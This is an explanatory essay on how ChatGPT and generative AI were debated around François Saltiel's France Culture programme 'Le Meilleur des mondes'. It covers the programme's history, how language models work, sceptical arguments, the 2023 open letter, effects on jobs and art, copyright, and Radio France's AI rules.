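# ChatGPT and generative AI on François Saltiel's radio programme "Le Meilleur des mondes"

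## The programme, its host and the arrival of ChatGPT

"Le Meilleur des mondes" is a weekly French radio debate programme about technology and society. The journalist François Saltiel launched it in September 2021 on France Culture, the public broadcaster Radio France's station for ideas, knowledge and the arts. The programme was in its second season, with its format and way of framing questions already established, when the American company OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in large collections of examples) then became a hard subject for the programme to avoid.

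### A Friday hour on France Culture

The station scheduled the new programme for Fridays from nine to ten in the evening. In its press kit for the autumn season, France Culture (2021) said the programme would debate the future and question the new technologies that are reshaping society, with three guests each week. In an editorial in the kit, Sandrine Treiner, then the station's director, listed it among her new weekly magazines as the one on the uses of digital technology. She also asked for analysis based more on research and experience than on self-proclaimed opinion. Across all its programmes, France Culture counted 1,583,000 listeners a day in the 2020–21 season, and it ranked second in France for podcasts.

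Before hosting the programme, Saltiel was a journalist on "28 minutes", a current-affairs programme on the Franco-German channel Arte, and taught at the IFP, the journalism and media institute of Université Panthéon-Assas in Paris. He had also published two books with Flammarion. The first, from 2018, whose title translates as *The Tea Seller Who Changed the World with a Hashtag*, collects stories of hashtags that transform people's lives. The second, *La Société du sans-contact: selfie d'un monde en chute* ("The contactless society: selfie of a falling world"), appeared in September 2020. The titles suggest a hopeful view of digital technology and a bleak one, though titles are weak evidence of what an author thinks. The programme would cover the range between those views a year later.

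On LinuxFr, a French site for users of free software, the listener vmagnin (2023) recommended the programme on 12 January 2023 in *Un podcast hebdomadaire sur notre dystopie quotidienne*, giving the same slot and aim as the official description. Four days later, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, the station announced an extension. According to Satellifacts' *France Culture* (2023), a trade-press notice, Saltiel would now spend every Friday from 8.30 to 11 p.m. on the station's channel on Twitch, a live-streaming platform, so that his guests could talk with viewers before and after the hour-long radio broadcast.

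### Huxley's title and the questions it sets

"Le Meilleur des mondes" is the French title of Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*. The novel is set in the year 632 "after Ford", when happiness is compulsory and freedom has disappeared, according to *Le meilleur des mondes, de Aldous Huxley* on Le Blog du Livre Audio. The French title also echoes an older phrase, "the best of all possible worlds", the doctrine of the philosopher Leibniz that Voltaire mocked in *Candide*, so a French listener may hear irony in it before thinking of Huxley.

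France Culture built its presentation of the programme on this double meaning. The text moves from fiction to reality, from utopia to dystopia, and from the promise of a better world to Huxley's world, and it describes the border as thin. This framing makes the main question about a technology the kind of future it leads to. It also places the good and bad futures close together, so a guest who praises an invention can expect to hear how it might go wrong. It leaves less room for the possibility that the technology works poorly, or works but changes little. The framing leans towards the negative because the programme is named after a dystopia. vmagnin seems to have heard it that way, since the heading of the recommendation translates as "a weekly podcast on our daily dystopia".

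The regime in Huxley's dystopia keeps its citizens content, and few of them want to leave. A programme with the novel's French title has reason to treat machines that please their users with suspicion, as well as those that threaten them.

An early episode combined fiction and social research, much as the programme's presentation text had promised. France Culture (2021) announced a public recording for 29 October 2021, eight weeks into the first season, at the Utopiales, a science-fiction festival in Nantes. The episode's question was "Que reste-t-il de nos dystopies ?" ("What is left of our dystopias?"), and the guests included Yannick Rumpala, a political scientist at Université Côte d'Azur, and the science-fiction writer Sylvie Denis.

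The other episode concerns machines more directly. On 17 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, Saltiel interviewed the philosopher Pierre Cassou-Noguès. The evidence is a one-line notice on his own website that gives the date, programme and interviewer (Cassou-Noguès, 2022, *Philosophy and contemporary technology*). He published *La Bienveillance des machines* that same year. The title plays on *bienveillance*, French for kindness, which Cassou-Noguès splits in *The Bene-Veillance of Machines* to bring out the sense of watching. His examples are apps that determine a person's mood, humanoid robots that adapt to someone's behaviour and cameras that guess gestures, all of which monitor people for those people's own good. He approaches these devices through the fictions people invent to live with them, and argues that technology also unsettles thought and emotion, down to the most intimate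 parts of life.

Drouillat (2022), in *Parutions récentes*, contrasted the book with the common picture of a hostile artificial intelligence that might one day seize power, and asked whether a "reign of machines" that care for humans might disturb human identity just as deeply. Delannay (2022), in *La Bienveillance des machines*, reviewed it under a subtitle that translates as "how digital technology transforms us without our knowing". This is close to Huxley's worry, and it would apply readily to a chatbot that answers politely at any hour. Saltiel and his guest probably discussed the book on air, given the year and the general subject, but the notice does not confirm it. It does show that the programme hosted a philosopher of technology to discuss contemporary machines well before the excitement over ChatGPT began.

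### What became of the programme, and what record it left

The programme kept its Friday slot for three seasons. France Culture's schedule for 2023–24, *La rentrée* (2023), kept it at nine o'clock and added a repeat on Saturdays at ten in the evening. It was the last of the week's specialist magazines at that hour, after education on Monday, the environment on Tuesday, justice on Wednesday and geography on Thursday. That autumn Saltiel also began a weekday column, "Un monde connecté" ("a connected world"), in the station's breakfast programme. It covered one item of technology news at 8.52, and he had about three minutes because the next item on the schedule started at 8.55.

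A year later, the debate programme "Le Meilleur des mondes" was missing from the full 2024–25 schedule issued by France Culture (2024), which gave no explanation. The education, environment and justice magazines moved to eight o'clock, and the Friday slot at that hour went to "Douce France", Nora Hamadi's new programme about life in France. Saltiel kept his morning column. For 2025–26, France Culture (2025) again gave him an hour-long programme, on Fridays at two in the afternoon. "La Fabrique de l'information" has a narrower subject than the earlier programme and covers how newsrooms and online creators make information and how disinformation works. His column was reduced to four mornings a week.

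Pod Engine, an independent podcast index, still lists a feed called *Le Meilleur des mondes*, with Saltiel as host and a latest episode dated 30 October 2026. According to its description, the feed now analyses the grand narratives of the media and the shaping of opinion. Its October episodes covered disinformation in the Brazilian elections and who sets musical trends. These subjects fall within the remit of "La Fabrique de l'information". France Culture either revived the earlier title or kept the earlier feed for the later programme, but the index does not show which.

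The programme's original three-guest debate format overlapped with ChatGPT for about nineteen months at most, from December 2022 to the summer of 2024. Saltiel made his later remarks, including those in his 2025 interview with Méta-Media, when he was mainly a columnist and then the host of a magazine about the media.

The programme survives mostly as audio rather than text. In January 2023, vmagnin found that every episode could be streamed from the programme's site, but only those from the previous two months could be downloaded. Pod Engine lists 82 episodes, fewer than three full seasons of weekly broadcasts would produce, and sells access to transcripts of 49 of them. The transcripts are machine-generated and poor; the free sample turns a French conversation into broken English, with "the house of disques" for a record company. Pod Engine also lists five recent guests but describes the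 show as not typically featuring guests.

The sources prove different things. Audio, or a reliable transcript, proves what someone said and makes it possible to tell a guest's claim from a question Saltiel asked to provoke debate. An episode notice, the short text the broadcaster publishes with an episode, proves the planned subject, guests and questions, but not the answers, and a question in a notice is not the host's opinion. A guest's own announcement proves an appearance and its date if the guest is precise. Cassou-Noguès also lists a podcast called "ChatGPT and the Bene-veillance of Machines" without naming a programme or host, so it can't safely be credited to Saltiel. Radio France's official guest lists, such as one for February 2026, give the programme, date and broad theme, so they too prove little more than that a guest appeared. The press kits, the trade notice and the listener's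 account establish the format and the dates, but none of them reports what anyone said on air about ChatGPT.

### How a large language model works

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. To train it, developers collect an enormous amount of writing and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program then repeatedly receives a passage with the continuation hidden and estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next.

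Suppose the passage is "the best of all possible" and the hidden token is "worlds". If the model gave "worlds" a probability $p$ of 0.02, the penalty, usually $-\ln p$, is about 3.9. If it had given 0.5, the penalty would have been about 0.7. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the penalty, and moves on to the next passage. Large models have billions of parameters. The model learns grammar, and a good deal about Voltaire, because both help it predict hidden tokens, without anyone entering grammar rules or lists of facts by hand.

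To write an answer, the model calculates probabilities for the next token, chooses one according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. It then repeats the process on the longer text until the answer is complete.

A model at this stage only continues documents. Given a question, it may produce four more, as if continuing an exam paper. OpenAI therefore trained it further to make it behave like an assistant. The model was first trained on examples of good replies written by people. Other people then ranked alternative replies from the model, and a second round of training made it more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred.

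The original version of ChatGPT did not check its finished sentences against facts about the world. In L'Humanité Magazine (2023), the physicist Patrick Flandrin, a former president of the French Académie des sciences, gave this as his first reservation, explaining that the system is designed to produce a likely answer, not necessarily a correct one. Likely answers are often correct, but when one is not, the result is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or invented.

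In Nota's *Le robot qui valait un milliard de singes* (2023), François Fleuret, who headed the machine-learning group at the University of Geneva, compared ChatGPT to, among other things, a highly gifted imitator and a child who had learned nothing at school except how to express itself. The article also said that ChatGPT could not yet look up facts, but chatbots can now search the web. Its observation that an apparently simple analysis of how words follow one another produced abilities far beyond anything the makers had taught the system still holds, and researchers still dispute whether those abilities amount to understanding.

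### What the release changed

Very little of this technology was new when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company had offered developers access to earlier language models since 2020, and most people already used some form of language technology. The journalist Sophie Chaulaic grouped ChatGPT with spellcheckers and automatic translators when she introduced the subject in *ChatGPT* (2023), a twelve-minute podcast from Université Toulouse Jean-Jaurès with the computational linguist Ludovic Tanguy.

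ChatGPT's release let anyone with a browser type a request in ordinary French and get a paragraph back, free of charge and without knowing how to program. Image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had reached the public the previous summer, so La Vie des idées (2025), a French journal of essays and reviews, slightly overstated the case when it called ChatGPT the first generative AI open to the general public. But ChatGPT produced text, the medium of homework, office letters and journalism, so teachers or reporters could test it on their own work in a few minutes.

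In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, Elon Musk and a number of experts published an open letter warning that "digital minds" could threaten the future of humanity. The essay in La Vie des idées traces the letter to a mythology about artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and notes that the philosopher Gilbert Simondon was criticising this sort of technological imagination in the 1960s. These roots in myth don't refute the letter, since its forecast could still come true, but they help explain why a text predictor with a chat window so quickly led people to argue about salvation and catastrophe, the terms used to present Saltiel's programme in 2021.

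## What ChatGPT can do, and whether the excitement was justified

In April 2023, within weeks of that letter, "Le Meilleur des mondes" broadcast "De ChatGPT à TikTok : repenser l'esprit à l'ère numérique" ("From ChatGPT to TikTok: rethinking the mind in the digital age"). It is the only episode about ChatGPT identified in the written record. One guest was Anne Alombert, a philosopher of technology at Université Paris 8 who was then a member of the Conseil national du numérique, a French advisory council on digital policy.

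The evidence for Anne Alombert's appearance is her own list of media appearances in Université Paris 8's *Anne Alombert*, which gives the title, station and month. The programme aired on Fridays, so the date was presumably 7, 14, 21 or 28 April. The list does not show who the other guests were, what Saltiel asked, what Alombert answered or whether anyone in the studio disagreed with her.

The title is still informative because it puts ChatGPT beside a video app. Alombert had already appeared on the programme in February 2022, a month after the council published its report on the attention economy, to discuss how to reinvent social networks. She returned in November 2023 for an episode on choice in the digital age. The programme seems to have grouped ChatGPT with the commercial services that compete for people's attention, rather than with the thinking robots of science fiction. None of the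 episode titles on record mentions AGI or catastrophic risk, but this is weak evidence that the programme neglected those subjects, since only a handful are on record and Pod Engine shows just the three latest.

### Alombert's case against the myth

Alombert published several articles on ChatGPT that same April. In the title of one, she asks whether it is intelligence or "artificial stupidity", and in that of another she promises to look behind "the myth of AI" at the dangers of "computational automata". She set out her full argument later in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (Alombert, 2025), where she also traces the open letter to a mythology. She objects first to talk of machines that "learn" and of "conversational agents", because both phrases implicitly credit a device with a mental life.

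Alombert draws on a 1980 lecture by the philosopher Georges Canguilhem. Scientists had legitimately used expressions such as "artificial brain" as models to guide research. Advertisers then borrowed them, which Canguilhem thought helped to hide the people making decisions behind the anonymity of the machine. Alombert finds the same exaggeration in the writings of Raymond Kurzweil, the American inventor and Google engineering director who popularised the "singularity", the idea that growing computing power will soon produce superhuman intelligence. She does not conclude that the technology is harmless, but she thinks people fear the wrong thing, because an industrial revolution is automating mental work and no digital mind is about to appear.

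Alombert asks what this automation does to human minds, and she approaches the question through Plato's *Phaedrus*. There the god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as a remedy for weak memory. Thamus replies that people who rely on written texts will stop exercising their memories and will recite things they have not understood. Plato's word for writing is *pharmakon*, which means both remedy and poison. Alombert argues that someone who asks ChatGPT for a letter hands over imagination as well as memory, because a letter writer has to picture the person who will read it.

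She probably said something close to this on air, given the episode's title, and she has since kept to this view. In *Aux miroirs de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), a conversation with Henri Verdier in La Grande Conversation, she again asks what technology does to individual and collective minds. She says that philosophy began with this question as alphabetic writing spread through Greece.

The criticism of vocabulary does not settle the worry about AGI, because a program can be dangerous without having a mind. Anyone who holds that worry can restate it in terms of what the program can do, without the words "intelligence" and "mind". The *Phaedrus* comparison also supports both sides, since literate societies did lose feats of memory but gained a great deal in exchange. But Alombert's concern applies even if ChatGPT works well, because the better it writes, the more people will be tempted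 to delegate to it.

### Three disputes under one word

Critics who called ChatGPT "hype" could mean that it performs worse than people believe, that its makers promise too much, or that it does not understand what it writes. These claims need different evidence. Trials on real tasks can settle the claim about performance. Promises about the future can only be checked later, however impressive today's demonstration is. Whether ChatGPT understands what it writes depends partly on what "understand" means.

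The mathematician Cédric Villani, who won the Fields Medal in 2010, wrote about ChatGPT in a magazine of the Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution. He is struck by the quality and relevance of its answers but denies that it thinks. He also says it is hard to predict how far the technology will disrupt daily life and civilisation.

In the popular science magazine *Pour la Science*, Delahaye (2024) leaned towards the opposite view. He printed sample exchanges with several chatbots, which he described as able to invent and explain jokes, and asked whether someone had finally put a broad intelligence into a machine. He warned that readers who tried the same questions would get different answers, because chance plays a part in each reply.

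Alombert notes that OpenAI's valuation passed 80 billion dollars about a year after ChatGPT's release. That figure reflects what investors expected the company to do later and is poor evidence of what the chatbot could do at the time.

### The argument from prediction

The most common sceptical argument in the French debate has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model only predicts text.
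2. Predicting text is not understanding.
3. So the model's apparent intelligence is an illusion.

The first premise is accurate about the initial training. The word "only" causes the trouble. Alombert compares ChatGPT to the autocomplete function on a phone and says that it produces the likeliest expressions from averages of past ones, which eliminates anything singular or new. But a model does not calculate one average over everything people have written. It estimates

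$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n),$$

the probability of the next token $x_{n+1}$ given all the tokens before it. "Worlds" is a rare word in general and a very likely one after "the best of all possible". An unusual request can therefore make an unusual continuation the most probable one.

Continuing some texts also takes more than remembering phrases. Few people have ever written down "347 × 86 =", for example, so counting past examples would not help much. A program that reliably gives the right answer to such problems (here 29,842) must be doing something equivalent to multiplication. "It predicts text" describes the form of the output and the original training target, but not the calculation that produces the output. The description also becomes less accurate after the later rounds of training, which reward replies that people prefer, even when these are not the likeliest continuation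 of a document.

The second premise may mean only that predicting and understanding are different things, which is true but proves little. The conclusion needs the stronger claim that a system trained to predict text cannot come to understand anything. Villani reaches this claim by definition. He writes that an intelligent being thinks, reflects and draws on its experience and sensations to find a way through a problem, whereas ChatGPT is a sophisticated mathematical formula working on a body of texts. If understanding requires sensations, ChatGPT cannot understand because it has none, and no answer it gives could count as evidence either way. Someone who takes understanding to be an ability, such as applying an idea correctly to a new case, has to test whether ChatGPT can do it.

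François Fleuret's account from June 2023 bears on the stronger claim. No source shows him as a guest of the programme, but he was a prominent French-speaking specialist at the time. Nota reports that he compared ChatGPT to, among other things, a nation of monkeys typing at random, and the article takes its title, "the robot worth a billion monkeys", from this image. The comparison is poor because random typists never learn from their mistakes, while a model in training does. Fleuret's term "emergent properties", for the abilities that went beyond ChatGPT's training, is more useful. If he is right, what a system is trained to do is a bad guide to what it ends up able to do. Similarly, natural selection favours only reproduction, but it produced animals that can see and plan. Surprising abilities do not amount to understanding, but they do weaken the claim that prediction rules it out.

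The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. A pocket calculator adds correctly without understanding numbers. If ChatGPT lacked understanding, its intelligence would be an illusion in one sense, but its performance would still be real.

Even so, the argument was still around in about May 2026, when the Apple Podcasts notice for another France Culture programme, Étienne Klein's "La Conversation scientifique", described AI as having no grasp of true or false and only spotting correlations. The guest was the philosopher Thomas Souverain, but the notice's wording may not match what he said.

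Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher known on YouTube as "Monsieur Phi", opens his 2025 book *La Parole aux machines* with the thesis that humans have lost their monopoly on language. The book's reviewer in La Vie des idées (2026) explains language models much as the sceptics do, in terms of prediction, but still considers the question of what the models understand worth a long book. The two camps largely agree on how the models work but disagree about what that implies.

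### Why fluency misleads

The sceptics have a stronger case about trust. A fluent, well-organised answer from a person is a fair sign that they know the subject. Listeners judge chatbots the same way, which is unsafe because chatbots hallucinate.

In one of Delahaye's samples, a chatbot is asked for the most populous city in France. It names Paris and gives its population as 2,175,261 on 1 January 2023. Paris is obviously right, but a reader cannot tell from the answer whether the population is correct, because a wrong figure would have looked just as precise.

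Alombert gives the example of invented quotations and references, which she says occur because nobody interprets the facts, checks the statements or debates them before the text appears. She compares the result to the speeches of the sophists, the paid teachers of rhetoric whom Plato attacked, who could argue persuasively for either side. She goes too far in saying that such texts have no relation to truth. ChatGPT's answers are so often correct because the writing used to train it was partly an attempt to describe the world. But this relation to truth is indirect, so a user who needs a reliable answer has to check it.

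### The open letter as warning and as promotion

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published the March 2023 letter. The letter asked developers to stop work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. According to Le Point, nearly 30,000 people joined the historian Yuval Noah Harari in signing. Le Point set up a video debate between Harari and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Harari feared that AI would lead to the collapse of civilisation. LeCun saw no reason to panic and dismissed the letter as an outcry from doomsayers.

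The simplest reading of the letter is as a warning, since it made a specific request that went against the leading company's commercial interests. It can also be read as promotion, because calling a product a possible threat to humanity implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. A pause would also have given slower competitors time to catch up. In her essay, Alombert stops short of accusing the signatories of marketing, but in June 2023 she published an article in *L'Humanité* under a title urging readers to break with "advertising ideologies" by speaking of "digital automata" instead of artificial intelligence.

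The signatories' interests help somewhat in choosing between these readings. Harari had no AI model to sell. Elon Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later, which makes it harder to assume his signature was sincere. Conduct is better evidence. A promoter would talk about the danger and continue development at the same pace, whereas someone who believes the warning should accept disadvantages because of it, for example by delaying a product or submitting to outside inspection, and should keep doing so even when rivals do not.

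The same suspicion persisted in September 2026. In *C'est une IApocalypse !*, a Radio France newsletter unconnected with Saltiel's programme, Becker (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Donald Trump called the danger a hoax, and others suspected an operation to manipulate opinion. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, together with Musk, wanted the race to slow down, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed any slowdown. Becker also reported that OpenAI had postponed its stock-market listing and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave safety as the reason. A company that sincerely believed its warnings should be willing to make such a sacrifice, although companies also delay listings for commercial reasons.

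The motive for warning of a danger does not show whether the danger is real. A company that exaggerates a risk for profit can still turn out to be right about it, and a disinterested historian can be wrong.

### The early doubts in late 2026

The doubt about novelty has held up least well. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI newsletter, November 2026). Averaging past writing would not have produced this proof. A day later *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so it supplies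 the verification that Alombert found missing from generated text. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that public models could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The newer tasks are harder and have checkable answers, and most of METR's tasks involve software.

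The doubt about reliability has held up better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people and that at least one model had previously got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. The excitement of that year was justified as a view of what these systems could become, but it was not yet a good reason to rely on their answers without checking them.

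## Effects on work, creation and information

Only one traceable episode of "Le Meilleur des mondes" touches on AI and employment, and AI was a side issue in it. No notice or guest's announcement mentions an episode devoted to generative AI in art, writing, music, film, education, journalism or friendship. Saltiel may well have made some, since few of the programme's titles are on record. His guests' work published elsewhere and an interview Saltiel gave provide better evidence.

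### Jobs, tasks and the people who label data

The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who studies the human labour behind digital services, was a guest on 22 March 2024 with the union leader Brahim Ben Ali and the sociologist Sophie Bernard. They discussed the European directive on platform work, which the EU had approved eleven days earlier to protect people who work through apps. In his own words rather than Saltiel's, Casilli (2024) writes that the question was whether the directive would really lift these workers out of the gig economy and offer them sustainable conditions, but he does not record anyone's answer.

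The panel covered drivers, couriers and content moderators, and AI came up in its discussion of data annotators, who label images, sort texts or grade a model's replies so that developers can train on the results. The people who ranked ChatGPT's replies during its training did this kind of work.

Casilli's view of AI and jobs centres on annotators, who prepare training data for very little money. Some forecasters expect AI to replace whole jobs, and others expect it to automate only certain tasks within them. Casilli argues that labour also moves towards annotators. In the title of one article, Casilli tells readers not to panic, because GPT-4 will not steal their jobs but simply recruit a crowd of underpaid micro-workers.

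He made the argument in print in Bremme (2023), *Le Big Bang de l'IA générative*, an issue of France Télévisions' media-trends review Méta-Media. He started from *GPTs are GPTs*, a March 2023 study, and noted that three of its four authors worked for OpenAI. The study estimated that about 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, a finding that is easy to misreport as a claim about jobs. In an interview that IHU Unisinos (2023) published in Portuguese that April, Casilli treated predictions of the end of work as marketing mixed with a faith in progress. He feared that work would become more precarious and more isolated.

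Casilli gave his best-known example on another programme, in a December 2023 interview for a France Inter report on AI and employment. He described "click farms" in Madagascar where people in precarious conditions spend days and nights training AI (Casilli, *Radio France Spotlights My Research on AI and African Supply Chains*). The directive he discussed with Saltiel three months later would not help these workers, since it covers platform work performed inside the EU.

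Some employers do claim that AI will replace workers outright. In February 2024, Casilli joined a panel organised by the union Solidaires Informatique about a French company that had announced AI would "replace" its staff. *Digital 'detox' is a form of class privilege* (Casilli, 2024) links to his post about the panel, which is headed by a question about what lay behind the press release.

By late 2026 there were figures to compare with these claims. The bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies had attributed to AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count could be too high, because a company with falling sales may prefer to blame AI, or too low, because it misses companies that stop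 hiring junior designers without laying anyone off. Goldman believes AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

On tasks, the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). A gap like this is what one would expect if writing code is only part of making software. Suppose, purely for illustration, that coding takes 36% of the work on a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The release then needs

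$$0.64 + \frac{0.36}{2.8} \approx 0.77$$

of the original effort, so the same team can produce about 30% more releases. People still have to decide what to build and find out whether it works.

Casilli was right that automating much of a job need not abolish it, but his title now looks too reassuring, because some people did lose their jobs. The counts of American layoffs and software releases don't test his main claim, because they don't include annotators in Madagascar. Labour could be moving there on a large scale without affecting either number.

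### Art, ownership and consent

Book publishers are also receiving more drafts without a matching rise in finished work. A publisher such as Québec Amérique used to receive about 3,000 manuscripts a year and received 10,000 in 2025, a large share of them AI-generated, according to Université Laval's *Trois chiffres pour mesurer l'impact de l'IA sur la culture* (2026). The figure comes from the legal director of a publishers' association. Editors have to sort through all these manuscripts, so a human author now competes with about three times as many submissions for their time.

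In music, the streaming service Deezer and the pollster Ipsos found in November 2025 that 97% of listeners could not tell an AI-generated piece from a human one. This matters commercially, but it does not determine whether the piece is art. Hugo Caselles-Dupré, a co-founder of the French art collective Obvious, says in Sorbonne Université's *When art meets artificial intelligence* that art depends on a person's desire to express a message and reach an audience, and that algorithms have no intentions for now. On this view, one of two identical recordings could be art and the other not, depending on how each was made, and a listener would have to be told which was which.

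Ministère de la Culture's *IA générative et création artistique* describes a portrait by the collective Obvious, the first AI-made work offered at auction, which shows a man from an invented family of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In place of a signature, it carries part of its algorithm. The formula rewards a program for making pictures that a second program cannot distinguish from real portraits, and it has no term for a message. If the portrait expresses one, it came from the three artists who invented the family, chose the image and signed it with the formula. Caselles-Dupré has a clear interest in a definition that makes him the artist, but the definition fits this case well.

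French and American copyright both require a human author, regardless of whether the work is good or even counts as art. A picture that a system produces with almost no human contribution may therefore belong to nobody, while someone who selects and reworks the output can claim what they added.

Artists can also object to the use of their work in training, regardless of the output's value or who owns it. In L'Œil de la Photographie's *Culture and AI*, Pascal Rogard, who heads the French dramatists' and composers' society SACD, calls generative AI a "pillage of data" and its makers a "band of thieves". He insists that copyright should promote creation without preventing innovation, and cites Netflix's investment in French productions. The law professor Alexandra Bensamoun sets out a programme under the acronym "ART", in which the "A" stands for authorisation. European law is weaker than that,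 since its exception for data mining generally allows use unless rights holders opt out. Lawyers dispute how far the exception covers generative AI.

American courts have not settled the question either. Two California judges found AI companies' training to be fair use in June 2025, though one said such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026, an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's summaries (The Rio Times reviews these rulings in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, November 2026). The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026 (Authors Alliance, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

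Some time after the open letter of March 2023, Saltiel chaired a public debate on generative AI at the Mucem, a museum in Marseille. His guests were the political scientist Charleyne Biondi and the artist Filipe Vilas-Boas, whose installations and performances satirise the idea of technological progress. Mucem's *Mystical AI, ethical AI?* lists questions for the debate that are more about power than about art: whether AI can escape existing systems of domination and serve democracy, and how to build the ethical AI that the internet giants themselves call for. The museum did not attribute these questions to Saltiel or answer them.

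### False news and Radio France's own rules

The philosopher Pierre Cassou-Noguès, Saltiel's guest in June 2022, had discussed ChatGPT and fake news with Antoine Roux by 22 February 2023. The podcast was an episode of "Médialogues", a programme of the Swiss broadcaster RTS, not of "Le Meilleur des mondes". Cassou-Noguès identifies the programme and interviewer in *ChatGPT and the Bene-veillance of Machines*, where he gives the topics but not what he said about them.

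In June 2025, Cassou-Noguès spoke to Radio France Internationale about AI-generated images presented as photographs. In *AI generated images induce a new form of life*, he says he examines their effect whether or not viewers know where they came from. He also says that "pyromaniac" images help people avoid the reality of the environmental crisis while contributing to it. If he is right, a "made with AI" label would prevent deception but not all of the harm.

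Radio France's *Annexe à la Charte d'engagements et d'usages de l'intelligence artificielle* (version of 1 March 2025) forbids staff to use AI to generate text, sound, graphics or video from scratch. The exceptions, all under human supervision, are teaching material about AI, including news about it and work against disinformation, and internal experiments not meant for the public. A programme about ChatGPT could therefore broadcast a sample of synthetic speech to explain the technology, but a producer could not use synthetic speech to fill a gap in the schedule.

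The annex classes ChatGPT as a "conversational agent" that is "in test for qualification", together with the French company Mistral's chatbot and the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E. Staff already had approval to transcribe recordings with Trint, translate with DeepL and check statistics with StatCheck, which Radio France developed with the research institute INRIA. They could also analyse documents and recordings with Google's NotebookLM, so the broadcaster had not excluded generative AI from everyday work. The rules distinguish between handling material that journalists already have and inventing new material. This distinction is sensible but not perfectly safe, because a transcript or summary can also contain an invented sentence.

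### Saltiel on talking to a machine

Saltiel set out his own view in a June 2025 interview with Alexandra Klinnik for Méta-Media, whose title translates as "Connected though we may be, we are not necessarily in conversation". The interview starts from his 2020 book on the contactless society and is mostly about phones and social networks. Saltiel treats chatbots as the latest stage of an older trend.

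Saltiel begins by arguing that companies make money from putting screens between people in exchanges that used to be direct. He borrows Sherry Turkle's phrase "alone together" for how people then come to expect more of technology as they expect less of one another. People also perform online, choosing photos with an audience in mind, and they soon learn that strong emotion and divisive opinions attract attention.

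Saltiel then turns to voice messages. The sender can talk for several minutes without interruption, and the recipient has time to prepare a reply. Because both keep control, he does not consider this a conversation, which would carry the risk of an unexpected reaction. Video calls reduce distance, but he notes, following the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, that callers who seem to look each other in the eye are looking at a camera.

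Generative AI also simulates the other person in a conversation. A chatbot simulates language, thought and understanding, sometimes has a first name, addresses the user with the familiar *tu* and gives advice. The user feels that an exchange is taking place, but Saltiel says there is none. He compares the chatbot to a vacuum cleaner that seems intelligent but is as stupid as any other.

Saltiel's line about the vacuum cleaner was good for an interview, but it poorly describes systems that can do research-level mathematics, and his argument doesn't need it. The argument doesn't quite work on unpredictability alone, because chatbots often surprise their users. It is stronger when based on what the user has at stake. Nobody at the other end can feel hurt or decide to end a friendship, and the user can close the window without owing anyone an explanation. Even a very capable machine could fail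 to be company in this sense. A lonely person might answer that such company is better than none, and Saltiel offers no evidence on whether chatbots relieve loneliness or deepen it.

Klinnik brought up one of Saltiel's "Un monde connecté" columns, which discussed Mark Zuckerberg's wish to make chatbots people's new friends. Saltiel replied that Zuckerberg had profited from Facebook, which had helped damage real relationships, and was now profiting again by offering a remedy for the loneliness he had partly caused. Cassou-Noguès worries that kindly machines, including companion robots, watch people. The two objections are compatible, since a chatbot can record everything its user tells it without being a person.

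The interview also suggests why the programme put ChatGPT beside TikTok in April 2023. Saltiel sees both as part of a business that offers substitutes for direct contact and tries to hold people's attention. He advises users who have scrolled for three hours to ask themselves what they were looking for, but he does not want to leave the problem to individuals. He expects nothing from the large American platforms, whose revenue depends on these mechanisms, and asks how Europe could punish manipulative design and make protection a selling point. He would rather develop ethical social networks than ban the existing ones, because teenagers also find communities and support there. He calls himself an optimist and is encouraged by full music festivals and the number of public talks.

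Saltiel also criticises general news organisations, which he says treat digital technology as a side of politics or health rather than as its own discipline. He had tried to cover it as its own discipline in "Le Meilleur des mondes", which has ended, according to an editor's note. He says journalists need to answer questions such as what an algorithm is and who designs it. These questions are much simpler than the choice between utopia and dystopia with which France Culture launched the programme, and listeners need the answers to make much sense of that choice.
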